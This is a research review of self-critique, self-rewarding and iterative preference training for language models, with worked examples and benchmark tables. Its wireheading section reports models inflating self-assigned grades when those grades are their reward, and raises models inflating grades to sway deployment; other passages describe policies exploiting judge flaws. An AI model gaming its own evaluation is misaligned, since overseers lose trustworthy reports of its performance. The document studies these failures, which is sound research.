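Zero-sum payoffs also remove a signal that judges can get from untrained critics. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critics were free to agree with the proposer, so whether they agreed was itself evidence, and in the successful pairings the judges became about as accurate as the critics. A critic rewarded only when the proposer loses will learn to object every time, as Bob nearly did. The judge then has to decide from each objection's content whether it is sound, which is the hardest part of the task for a weak judge.

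## Is self-critique a form of self-play?

Self-critique is self-play only if the critic gains when the writer fails. Debate rewards the critic this way, but self-critique methods usually give the writer and the critic the same goal, or give the critic no reward. The equilibrium theorems do not apply to such methods, so the case for them depends on how well a model can judge its own work.

### A model revises its own draft

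Self-Refine (2023) is the basic form of self-critique. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it and revises it, and may repeat this several times with frozen weights. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) starts with a similar cycle but uses it to produce training data. The model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer against a written principle, such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to give the rewritten answer directly. A later stage uses AI feedback to train a separate reward model, which stays fixed during reinforcement learning, as Yuan and colleagues point out.

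Neither cycle has opposed players. If the writer and the critic were each paid for the quality of the final answer, they would gain and lose together, so their payoffs could not add to a constant. In Self-Refine, the writer and the critic also don't learn, so regret bounds don't apply.

Revision can make answers worse. Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are right, and the critic's advice fixes 5 of the 20 wrong ones but spoils 10 of the right ones. Accuracy then falls to 75%. To raise accuracy in this case, the advice would have to fix wrong drafts at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The required ratio increases as the drafts become more accurate.

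Early tests found losses of this kind. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews this work and reports that Self-Refine levels off after a few iterations. It also cites Jie Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and often did worse after revising. Other researchers found that models often failed to fix an error even when told where it was. A method called RISE addresses this by fine-tuning models to revise their failed attempts.

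The models in those tests were far weaker than today's, so the results do not establish a limit on what a model can correct unaided. But newer self-improving systems still rely on outside checks. One example, described by Zhang and colleagues, is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and tests the changes on external benchmarks.

### The gap between checking and generating

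A model can learn from its own judgments if it is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this idea into a measurable quantity. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average quality of a policy's answers, and let $\pi_g$ be the policy that results from giving more weight to answers that a grader $g$ scores highly. The generation-verification gap is

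$$\text{gap}(\pi, g) = J(\pi_g) - J(\pi)$$

In self-improvement, $g$ is the model itself. If the new model, trained on the selected answers, matches their quality to within an error $\varepsilon$, it improves on the old model by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. For example, with a gap of 10 points and a training error of 3 points, accuracy rises by at least 7 points.

For a small example, suppose a model answers correctly half the time. It writes two answers to each question, and a grader picks one. Both answers are right 25% of the time and both are wrong 25% of the time, so the grader's choice matters only in the other half of cases. If it picks the right answer in 70% of those, accuracy after selection is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60, and the gap is 10 points. For a model with accuracy $p$ and a grader that is right in a share $a$ of the mixed pairs, the formula is

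$$\text{gap} = p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

The gap is zero if the grader scores answers at random, and negative if it tends to score wrong answers higher. It is also zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, because selecting among them can't change the accuracy.

Repeating the process gives very different results depending on whether the grader's errors are spread evenly across questions or concentrated on some of them. The table assumes that each round of training exactly reproduces the selected answers. In the middle column, the grader is right 70% of the time on every question. In the last column, it is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, which also averages 70%.

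| Round | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on a quarter of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 69.6% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 74.5% |
| Limit | 100% | 75% |

The two graders look identical after one round, but the one with concentrated errors trains the model to answer a quarter of the questions wrongly every time. Concentrated errors are more realistic for a model that grades itself, because a misconception that produces a wrong answer is also likely to make that answer look right.

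Song and colleagues measured the gap in models released up to 2024. They drew 128 responses to each question, had the model grade each one, and compared accuracy before and after discarding the lower-graded responses. On mathematics problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing with almost every grading method, while larger ones improved. With some methods, models pretrained with more computation captured a steadily larger share of the possible improvement.

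The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, the Qwen-2 models gained less than one percentage point at every size, presumably because recognizing a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8%, but selection added 17 points. Smaller models gained almost nothing from selection on the same puzzles, although checking a finished sudoku takes only a few simple rules, so a task that is easy to check helps only if the model can carry out the check.

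When Song and colleagues repeated the process on mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to solve a problem within one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it within many. Rare correct answers were disappearing, as in the last column of the table.

### Sharpening what a model already rates highly

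Self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, so any improvement must come from better use of what it already has. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this sharpening, which means shifting a model's probability towards the responses it rates most highly. As a simple rating, the paper uses the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives the whole response. Under this rating, a model counts as sharpened if, on all but a small fraction of prompts, it nearly always gives the original model's most likely response.

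This can help because a model often fails to produce its own most likely response. Suppose it starts an answer with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. After "yes" it chooses evenly between two explanations, so each complete response has a probability of 0.30. After "no" it always gives the same explanation, so that response has a probability of 0.40. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to "yes", although the most likely complete response begins with "no". Finding the most likely complete response can be very hard, but computing the probability of a given one is easy.

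Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 responses and keeping the most likely one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. Training a model on the selected responses also helped. However, the method needs enough samples to find the most likely response, and their worst-case bound grows with the average of 1/p, where p is that response's probability. For a 50-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token, p is only about 0.5%, so 1/p is about 194.

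*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to repeated rounds in which each new model supplies the ratings for the next. It proves that a single round can fail if the initial model spreads its probability too thinly, and that the influence of a poor initial model shrinks exponentially over further rounds. The remaining error falls with the square root of the number of samples. However, the theorem counts a model as successful if it gives its own preferred answer more than half the time, whether or not that answer is right.

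For example, suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With a KL penalty weight of 1, an exact update squares each probability and rescales them to sum to 1. The top answer rises to 0.46 after one round, 0.73 after three and 0.99 after five. If it is correct, accuracy more than doubles. If the correct answer is the one that started at 0.35, accuracy falls to 25% after three rounds and 1% after five. More rounds cannot correct the mistake because exact updates never change the order of the answers.

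Neither theory involves an opponent. The gain depends on whether the model's ratings are accurate, and an equilibrium theorem would not establish that either. The theory of Fu and colleagues covers only some self-rewarding methods, because in the best-known version the model writes an assessment and a score instead of reading off a probability.

### A model trains on its own grades

That version comes from Yuan and colleagues, who used Llama 2 70B. In each round of self-training, the model writes four responses to a prompt and grades each one three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades become a training pair for DPO, unless their grades are equal.

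| Iteration | Training added | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average response length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human demonstrations and grading examples checked against human rankings | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| 2 | 3,964 self-graded pairs | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 6,942 self-graded pairs | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

Only the second and third iterations used the model's own grades. The human-checked grading examples had already raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and self-training added another 3 points, so most of the judge's improvement came from human data. The later gains occurred even though the self-graded pairs contained no examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became a better judge because it became better at following instructions in general.

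The win rates are hard to interpret because the responses more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, tends to favour longer answers. Human judges also preferred later iterations in a small blind comparison, but people may favour length too. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives better evidence from a later experiment that controlled for length during training. Four iterations of self-rewarding raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from 22.92% to 35.49%, while its average response length grew only from 1,899 to 2,005, so length cannot account for all of the gain. Training the model on its judgments as well as its responses raised the win rate to 39.44%.

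Self-rewarding looks more like self-play than Self-Refine does, because two responses from the same model compete for a higher grade. But the payoff changes whenever the model changes, so the equilibrium guarantee, which requires a fixed payoff, doesn't apply.

The failure can occur in just two rounds. Suppose the first round's judge prefers response A to B 90% of the time, and the second round's judge prefers B to A 90% of the time. A policy that gives A in the first round and B in the second wins half its games against itself in both rounds. Always giving A, or always giving B, would have won only 30% on average against the same opponents, so the policy's regret is −0.2. In a fixed game, regret that low would mean that no opponent could beat the average policy, which gives each response half the time. Under the second judge, however, always giving B beats it 70% of the time.

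### Keeping good and bad answers apart

Self-rewarding also weakens its own training signal. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran it for four iterations on Llama3.1-8B and scored the training pairs with GPT-4o-mini. The difference in score between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the model's representations of the two became more similar. The DPO update depends on the difference between the gradient that makes the chosen response more likely and the gradient that does the same for the rejected response. The paper proves a bound on this difference in terms of the distance between the representations, so the update should vanish as the two responses converge.

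Training had not stalled by then, since the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison with GPT-4, rose from 10.99% after the first iteration to 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69%. A shrinking difference is also partly a sign of success, because a model that no longer writes bad responses has none to reject, but it gives the model less to learn from. In a similar experiment in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the length-adjusted win rate of a model that judged its own responses fell from 21.80% to 16.86% in the third iteration. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every iteration may have contributed.

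Temporal Self-Rewarding restores the contrast by drawing responses from different stages of training. It compares the current model's worst response with the initial model's worst, and rejects whichever scores lower. It then trains a temporary model on these pairs, and uses that model's best response as the chosen one if it scores higher than the current model's best. After two iterations, which take about as much computation as four ordinary iterations, Llama3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.44%. Most of the gain comes from rejecting the initial model's responses, which alone gave 29.06% after four iterations. On Llama3.1-70B, the full method did little better than ordinary self-rewarding, with 33.66% against 32.91%.

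Wang and colleagues also replaced the model's own grades with those of an outside judge. A judge with 6 billion parameters gave about the same results as self-grading, and one with 13 billion gave clearly better results. So the only advantage of self-grading was that developers didn't need a separate judge.

A second remedy addresses pairs of responses that are almost equally good. Ordinary self-rewarding still has to name a winner, and DPO then treats the choice as certain. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare the current model's rankings with those of the previous iteration and use the rate of agreement, $C$, as a measure of confidence. If $z$ is the difference between the two responses' DPO scores, the loss becomes

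$$-C\log\sigma(z) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-z)$$

With $C = 0.8$, the loss is lowest at $z = \ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, where the model predicts that the chosen response wins 80% of the time. With $C = 0.5$, it is lowest at zero, so training does not separate the responses. With ordinary labels, $C$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as $z$ grows. Wang and colleagues report that the method made rankings more consistent and improved alignment in models of around 7 billion parameters. Successive versions can still agree confidently on the wrong winner, for example if both favour long responses.

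The formulation in *CREAM* also shows that self-rewarding can be far from a zero-sum game. In one step, the model chooses the labels that minimize the DPO loss, and in the next it updates its policy to minimize the same loss. The judge and the policy therefore share an objective. Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between the two steps converges if each minimization is solvable, but the proof does not require the labels to be correct.

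Another way to keep bad examples distinct is to take them from outside the loop. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses responses that real users complained about as its rejected examples. Such complaints are common. Users complained in about 12% of the conversations in the dataset and expressed satisfaction in 5%. This method brings back human judgment, so the model no longer learns only from itself.

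### When the grade itself is the reward

A model rewarded for the grade it gives itself has an incentive to inflate that grade. Africa and Ting tested this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. In their theory, if honest work earns at most 0.7 and a model can always award itself 1, awarding itself 1 is the better strategy in every round, however many rounds follow.

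The experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning on three tasks: classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. In one condition, the models answered and the reward came from an outside measure. In another, they also graded themselves, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the last, their own grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's average reward in this last condition rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 with outside rewards. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Inflation did not always come with low accuracy, since Mistral still got 75% of arithmetic problems right while overstating its grades.

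When the grades did not affect the reward, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55, which Africa and Ting attribute to ordinary overconfidence. The accuracy measure may exaggerate the inflation because it counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score poorly. The difference between the two conditions is more informative because both used the same prompts and measure.

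Yuan and colleagues' method is less exposed to this failure. It uses grades only to rank responses, so adding a point to every grade would change nothing, and giving every response full marks would leave no pairs to train on. DPO also reinforces the response, not the text of the grade. The greater danger is that the model learns to write responses that it overrates as a judge, such as long ones.

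Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understood how its grades are used might inflate them to influence whether developers deploy it. They experimented with two small models and did not test for this.

### A critic with its own reward

A critic that has its own reward can be an opponent, as in debate training, or a partner. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic that gets more reward when the writer improves. The paper calls this a positive-sum game and uses it to make models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

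The writer answers a user, and the critic labels the answer as unsafe, as an unnecessary refusal, or as satisfactory. If there is a problem, the critic sends advice and the writer revises. A judge model then gives each version of the answer a score of 1 if it is both safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The writer earns this score. The main part of the critic's reward is the change in the writer's score:

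$$R_{\text{critic}} = R_{\text{writer}}(\text{revised}) - R_{\text{writer}}(\text{previous})$$

If the critic's advice turns an unsafe answer into a good one, the writer earns 1 for the final answer and the critic also earns 1. If the revision is still unsafe, both earn 0. The payoffs add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the game is not constant-sum.

This matters because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, whereas a cooperative game can have both good and bad equilibria. Suppose 60% of the writer's first answers are satisfactory. That share rises to 95% if the writer follows useful advice and falls to 50% if it follows useless advice. Each cell in the table below gives the writer's score and then the critic's.

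| | Writer follows advice | Writer ignores advice |
|---|---|---|
| Critic gives useful advice | 0.95, 0.35 | 0.60, 0 |
| Critic gives useless advice | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.60, 0 |

An equilibrium can consist of useful advice that the writer follows or useless advice that the writer ignores. In the second case, the writer would do worse by following the advice, and the critic would gain nothing by improving it while the writer ignores it. Both players can therefore have low regret even when the advice is useless.

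Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk by also rewarding the critic for labelling answers correctly, so it still gets a training signal when the writer ignores its advice. The critic earns the improvement reward only if its label was correct. Without this condition, the improvement reward dominated and labelling became less accurate during training. The two models also started from a favourable point, since advice from an untrained critic already reduced both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. However, the untrained critic intervened far too often, and training largely taught it when not to intervene.

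After training, unsafe answers to a set of adversarial prompts fell from 39.0% for the original model to 4.6%, and unnecessary refusals on a set of harmless but sensitive prompts fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. These figures are for the writer and critic working together, because developers deploy both. The critic's explanations contributed to the result. A fixed message stating the correct label worked less well than the trained critic's advice, especially at getting the writer to answer harmless questions it had refused.

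The critic also has less to learn from as the writer improves. The writer learns to give good first answers as well as good revisions, and late in training most of its first answers need no advice. Self-rewarding has a similar problem when chosen and rejected responses become more alike.

A cooperative critic has no incentive to expose answers that fool the judge. If the judge mistakes a vague answer for a safe one, the critic and the writer both get a higher reward when the critic recommends vagueness and the writer follows the advice. A critic in a debate would gain by exposing the vagueness, but it would also gain by inventing other flaws.

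## What do test scores show from one iteration to the next?

When a fixed judge labels the responses, test scores usually rise most in the first iteration and less in the second. They sometimes fall in the third, and most published runs stop after that iteration.

The usual test is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model answers 805 instructions and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Wu and colleagues used it to compare SPPO with iterative DPO and iterative IPO, with the preference model PairRM labelling the responses for all three. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, used a different judge and compared DPO with three variants:

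- XPO adds a term that pushes the policy away from responses the reference policy would give, so that it explores.
- SimPO drops the reference policy and scores a response by its average log probability per token.
- POWER-DL, their own method, tries to limit the damage from labels that are wrong by chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose score is 1 point lower still wins 27% of the time, so a single comparison can easily mislead. POWER-DL lets each label drift towards what the model already prefers, so a rarely seen pair soon stops affecting training.

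The table gives win rates in per cent, corrected for the length of the answers.

| Method | Model | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | Wu and colleagues |
| DPO | Mistral-7B | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 | Wu and colleagues |
| IPO | Mistral-7B | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 | Wu and colleagues |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B | 22.92 | 31.73 | 35.15 | 38.77 | Wu and colleagues |
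| DPO | Llama-3-8B | 33.41 | 40.02 | 42.15 | 42.38 | Rashidinejad and Tian |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B | 33.41 | 40.96 | 41.33 | 42.42 | Rashidinejad and Tian |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B | 33.41 | 38.91 | 41.15 | 41.97 | Rashidinejad and Tian |
| POWER-DL | Llama-3-8B | 33.41 | 41.42 | 43.48 | 46.55 | Rashidinejad and Tian |

In every row, the first iteration adds between 5 and 9 points, more than the next two combined. DPO's scores declined in one experiment and levelled off in the other, so the decline is not inherent to DPO. The two experiments used different starting models, judges and tuning, any of which could explain the difference.

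Scores from different papers are not comparable. Both sources started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but one reports a score of 22.9% for it and the other 33.4%. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 28.6% for the same model.

Small changes within a row don't mean much either. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Nan and colleagues repeated each training run three times, and the scores of identical runs had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.1 points. DPO's drop of 1.9 points on Mistral-7B could therefore be chance, but IPO's drop of 3.7 points over two iterations is less likely to be.

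Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. The company Snorkel had already run three rounds of iterative DPO from the same Mistral model, also with PairRM as the judge. Its final model scored 26.39%, four points above the DPO model that Wu and colleagues trained and two points below SPPO.

### Three measures of the same runs

Wu and colleagues evaluated their Mistral-7B models with PairRM (the judge used in training), judges based on GPT-4, and tests that have known answers. Whether later iterations helped depends on the measure. The table lists the scores after iterations 1, 2 and 3.

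| Measure | Start | DPO | IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does PairRM prefer newer versions to older ones? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlpacaEval win rate, not corrected for length | 14.72 | 20.44, 24.46, 23.39 | 20.77, 23.38, 22.47 | 23.51, 27.62, 31.02 |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,676 | 1,723, 2,028, 2,189 | 1,693, 2,660, 2,760 | 1,855, 2,019, 2,163 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.93 | 40.33, 39.95, 32.30 | 43.75, 39.20, 37.45 | 43.82, 44.35, 42.68 |
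| Average of six tests with known answers | 65.74 | 65.62, 65.38, 64.52 | 66.52, 64.66, 64.72 | 66.67, 66.75, 66.40 |

All three methods kept improving on PairRM scores, partly because Wu and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. The improvement shows that training achieved its aim, but not whether the aim was a good one.

The clearest damage is in mathematics. DPO lost 9.6 points on GSM8K, 7.7 of them in the third iteration, even though its PairRM scores were still improving. Its scores on the other five tests rose by about half a point on average. GSM8K is the only one of the six tests that requires the model to write out a solution; the others are multiple choice. The loss may therefore reflect a change in how the model writes more than a loss of knowledge, although a user who asks for a solution would be affected either way.

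Wu and colleagues suggest an "alignment tax", meaning that training on preferences can weaken a model's other abilities. The size of this effect varies a lot. Llama-3-8B lost only one point on GSM8K with SPPO, and its average over the six tests rose from 68.37 to 70.29. Even a single round of training can do harm. In experiments by Rashidinejad and Tian, one round of DPO lowered one model's GSM8K score from 37.1 to 32.5, but raised the score of another model, which had different training data, from 47.3 to 52.8.

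Scores from judges in the same model family can move in opposite directions during a run. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-part questions on a 10-point scale, SPPO fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first iteration, when its AlpacaEval score rose most. Its MT-Bench score then rose to 7.49 in the second iteration and 7.59 in the third. DPO's MT-Bench score rose from 7.06 to 7.09 in the third iteration, while its AlpacaEval score fell. The timing of a plateau also depends on the test. SimPO gained 2.2 points on AlpacaEval in the second iteration and 0.8 in the third, but on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, it gained 0.2 points in the second and 3.7 in the third.

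PairRM's preferences remained useful through SPPO's third and last iteration. Wu and colleagues had each SPPO model write 16 answers to every instruction and kept the one PairRM ranked highest. This selection raised the AlpacaEval score by 3.9 points after the first iteration and by 3.6 points after the third. If SPPO had been exploiting PairRM's errors on a large scale, the answers PairRM ranked highest should have stopped scoring better with AlpacaEval's separate judge.

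### Length bias

A judge has a length bias if it prefers longer answers more often than their content justifies. This effect appears in IPO's second iteration, where the average answer grew by 57% and the uncorrected win rate rose by 2.6 points, while the length-corrected win rate fell by 2.7 points.

AlpacaEval corrects for length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model that wrote the answer, the difficulty of the instruction, and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win rates. Suppose for a typical instruction the model's quality contributes −0.9 to the log-odds of winning and its answer's extra length contributes +0.5. The predicted win rate is 40% with the length term and 29% without it.

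Length accounted for nearly all of the difference in test win rate between two versions of SPPO. During training, one version estimated each response's win rate from five samples and the other from two. After three iterations, the five-sample version's answers averaged 2,163 characters and its uncorrected win rate was 31.0%, compared with 1,961 characters and 28.2% for the two-sample version. After correction for length, the win rates were 28.5% and 28.3%.

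The correction applies only to the test score, so PairRM can still reward length during training. It also doesn't adjust for other features that might sway a judge, such as a confident tone, and it can underrate a model whose longer answers win because they contain more useful information.

Training on a model's own responses seems to make the length problem worse. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B with DPO on other models' responses, ranked by PairRM, and its answers averaged 1,623 characters. When they used the model's own responses instead, ranked the same way, the average rose to 2,198. The length-corrected win rate also rose, from 20.8% to 23.7%, so the longer answers were not just padding.

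Shen and colleagues found that responses grew even longer over repeated iterations. They suspect that a model's own responses are too alike for a judge to rank reliably, and that DPO then exaggerates the small differences between them. The model's own pairs of chosen and rejected responses scored 0.86 on a measure of similarity, compared with 0.64 for pairs from other models. SimPO, whose loss divides by response length, still produced much longer answers than the other methods in their iterative comparison.

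### What happens after the third iteration

Liu and colleagues trained for up to 42 iterations, far more than usual. They split about 60,000 prompts into six parts and used one part per iteration, so 42 iterations went through the set seven times. They used a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, because each iteration took about five hours on eight GPUs and the full run took nearly nine days.

One experiment compared iterative IPO, INPO with a weak penalty, INPO with a strong penalty, and COMAL, which periodically updates its reference policy. For the first two passes, COMAL was the same run as INPO with the weak penalty.

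- Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, but fell behind after the first pass as its answers rapidly grew longer.
- INPO with the weak penalty made little progress from the second pass to the fourth, and even slipped slightly.
- Both versions of INPO declined after the fifth pass.
- COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass.

The best version of COMAL beat the best version of every other method, but it won only 51.30% of comparisons against the closest one, INPO with the weak penalty. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, that is 413 wins to 392, a lead that chance could easily produce. The last version of COMAL had a larger lead, winning 56.77% against the last version of the same method, so COMAL's main advantage was that it kept its gains through the end of training.

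The preference model that labelled the training data was also the evaluator in these comparisons. Liu and colleagues chose this model to test each method on the game it was trained to play. The results are therefore relevant to the convergence theorems, but they don't show whether people would prefer COMAL's answers.

Liu and colleagues also tested each run's best and last versions against fixed models. The table gives their win rates in per cent against the starting model and against a model trained with one round of DPO.

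| Method | Against the starting model: best, last | Against one-round DPO: best, last |
|---|---|---|
| INPO, weak penalty | 73.7, 68.6 | 66.2, 61.1 |
| INPO, strong penalty | 77.0, 70.4 | 69.8, 63.0 |
| COMAL | 74.5, 74.5 | 70.6, 67.8 |

INPO's score from the judge used in its training fell by 5 to 7 points. Flaws in the judge cannot explain this drop, because a policy that exploits a judge's errors should keep scoring well with that judge. COMAL's score also fell, but by less.

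COMAL's stability might have come from either or both of two changes made at the same time. When Liu and colleagues updated the reference policy, they also increased the penalty on large steps fivefold to stabilize training. INPO still declined with the larger penalty throughout, which suggests that the penalty alone was not enough.

### Are these declines cycles?

Theory predicts that some of these methods can cycle through policies when preferences are cyclic. A falling test score is not enough to show this, because the policy may simply be getting worse. A run has cycled if, under the training judge, each version beats the one before it but a later version loses to an earlier one. For example, version 2 might beat version 1 and version 3 beat version 2, while version 1 beats version 3. If version 3 instead loses to both earlier versions, it has deteriorated.

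Wu and colleagues published the matches needed for this test, with PairRM as the judge. Newer versions of the DPO, IPO and SPPO models beat older ones, so there is no sign of a cycle. The DPO and IPO scores fall on AlpacaEval because PairRM and the outside judge rank responses differently. But three iterations may be too few for a cycle to appear, and win rates averaged over many prompts can hide cycles on individual prompts.

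The plateaus that Rashidinejad and Tian found are unlikely to be cycles either. Their judge was a reward model that gave each response a single score, so the resulting preferences could not be cyclic.

Nan and colleagues also used a reward model, and their results show that a run can fail badly even without cyclic preferences. They ran three iterations of INPO with different step sizes. At the default step size, the corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 28.6% to 45.8%. With a step eight times as large, it ended at 26.8%, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 36.4% to 17.7%. All three repetitions of that run finished below the starting model on every test. An unstable run can therefore look like the failure that game theory predicts but have a different cause.

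The long run by Liu and colleagues is better for detecting cycles, because its judge compares pairs of responses directly and INPO declined under that judge. A match between INPO's best version and its last would be decisive, but the published tables don't include one because they compare different methods.

The available results look more like deterioration than cycling. Both versions of INPO lost ground against all three fixed opponents, which were the starting model and models trained with one round of DPO or IPO. A cycling policy would more likely lose ground against some opponents and gain against others. The final models from the four iterative methods also rank consistently, with COMAL first, then INPO with the weak penalty, iterative IPO, and INPO with the strong penalty. Giving each model a single rating reproduces all six win rates between them to within about 1.5 points, less than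 the sampling error of 1.8.

One result hints at something more complicated. Among the best versions, INPO with the strong penalty did better than INPO with the weak penalty against all three fixed opponents, yet it won only 46.2% of their direct comparisons. No single rating can account for that pattern. It isn't a cycle, but it shows that a model can beat old opponents by more than a strong rival does and still lose to that rival.

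### Newer and larger experiments

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports the same early peak. The length-corrected win rate of iterative DPO against GPT-4.1-nano peaked at 28.7% in the second iteration and fell to 23.4% in the third, a larger drop than any in the earlier runs. A variant that built each new reference policy by merging earlier models was still improving at the third iteration, when it reached 38.8%.

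*ImProver 2* (2026) found a similar pattern in formal mathematics, where a model learned to rewrite proofs to be shorter or better organized. Scores for reducing dependencies peaked in the second round, and scores for length and modularity peaked in the third. Later rounds either did not improve the results or made them worse. Proof length can be measured without judging quality, so early peaks can occur even without a judge that favours long answers.

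There is less evidence from larger models. A later version of the COMAL paper by Liu and colleagues moves from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. COMAL's win rates against every other method tested were above 60.2% with Llama and above 56.8% with Qwen, much clearer leads than the original 51.30%.

Shen and colleagues trained models as large as Llama-3-70B and Mistral Large, which reached corrected AlpacaEval scores of 60.5% and 67.8%. However, they reported only the iteration with the highest Arena-Hard score for each model. Large models can clearly benefit from iterative training, but we can't tell from these results whether their scores later fell. Choosing each iteration by its Arena-Hard score also slightly inflates the reported Arena-Hard results.

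## Why do the gains stop, and what makes them resume?

Gains can stop for at least six reasons, and the resulting curves look similar. Experiments give some support to four of them: the policy exploits the judge, useful problems run out, responses lose variety, or a model that writes the problems starts writing bad ones. The evidence for the other two, that training reaches a fixed point or enters a cycle, is more indirect.

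The cleanest way to tell the causes apart is to copy a stalled model, change one thing in the copy's training and continue both runs. Most of the experiments below don't quite do this, but several come close.

| Possible cause | What else should happen | Change that should restart the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached a fixed point | The policy stops changing, and a new opponent trained against it gains nothing | A new dataset, objective or reference policy |
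| The policies are cycling | Each version beats the one before, but a late version loses to an early one | Training against a mixture of earlier versions |
| The policy exploits the judge | The judge's scores rise while an independent measure falls | Retraining the judge on the policy's current responses |
| Useful problems have run out | On most problems, nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail | New problems of suitable difficulty |
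| Responses have lost variety | Many attempts at a problem achieve little more than one | A training rule that keeps responses varied |
| The problem writer has degenerated | The solver has plenty of new problems to learn from but gets no better at the target ones | A better reward for the writer |

### Fixed points and cycles

At a fixed point, more training on the same objective changes nothing. SPIN reaches one when its model matches its dataset. A flat score doesn't prove that a run has reached a fixed point, because a low learning rate also flattens the curve. Training a new opponent against the frozen policy, a test KataGo failed, would give stronger evidence.

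If a penalty for deviating from a reference policy created the fixed point, moving the reference policy should restart progress. The long COMAL run fits this prediction, although the researchers strengthened another penalty at the same time.

The DPO, IPO and SPPO runs showed no sign of cycling. If a run did cycle, training against a mixture of earlier versions should help more than new prompts would, because new prompts don't prevent each version from losing the ability to beat older ones.

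### Retraining the judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score highly on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the whole process four times to see whether a policy would keep exploiting its reward model.

The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges, and its scores were treated as the true ones. In each iteration, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model picked the better one. A new small reward model then learned from these choices, and the policy trained on the small model's scores.

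In the first iteration, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth iteration it stayed positive at that distance. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the true scores had also narrowed.

This is good evidence that the judge was the problem. In the most reliable version, every iteration restarted the policy from the same model, so the improvement must have come from the reward model. Part of it came from more data, since reward models trained on all the choices so far did best. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 choices also did much better than the first one, which was trained on the same number, so judgments of the current policy's responses help for reasons beyond their quantity.

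A better judge did not always help a policy recover. In one version, each iteration continued from the last policy instead of restarting. The policy had already exploited the early reward models, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth iterations. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its responses.

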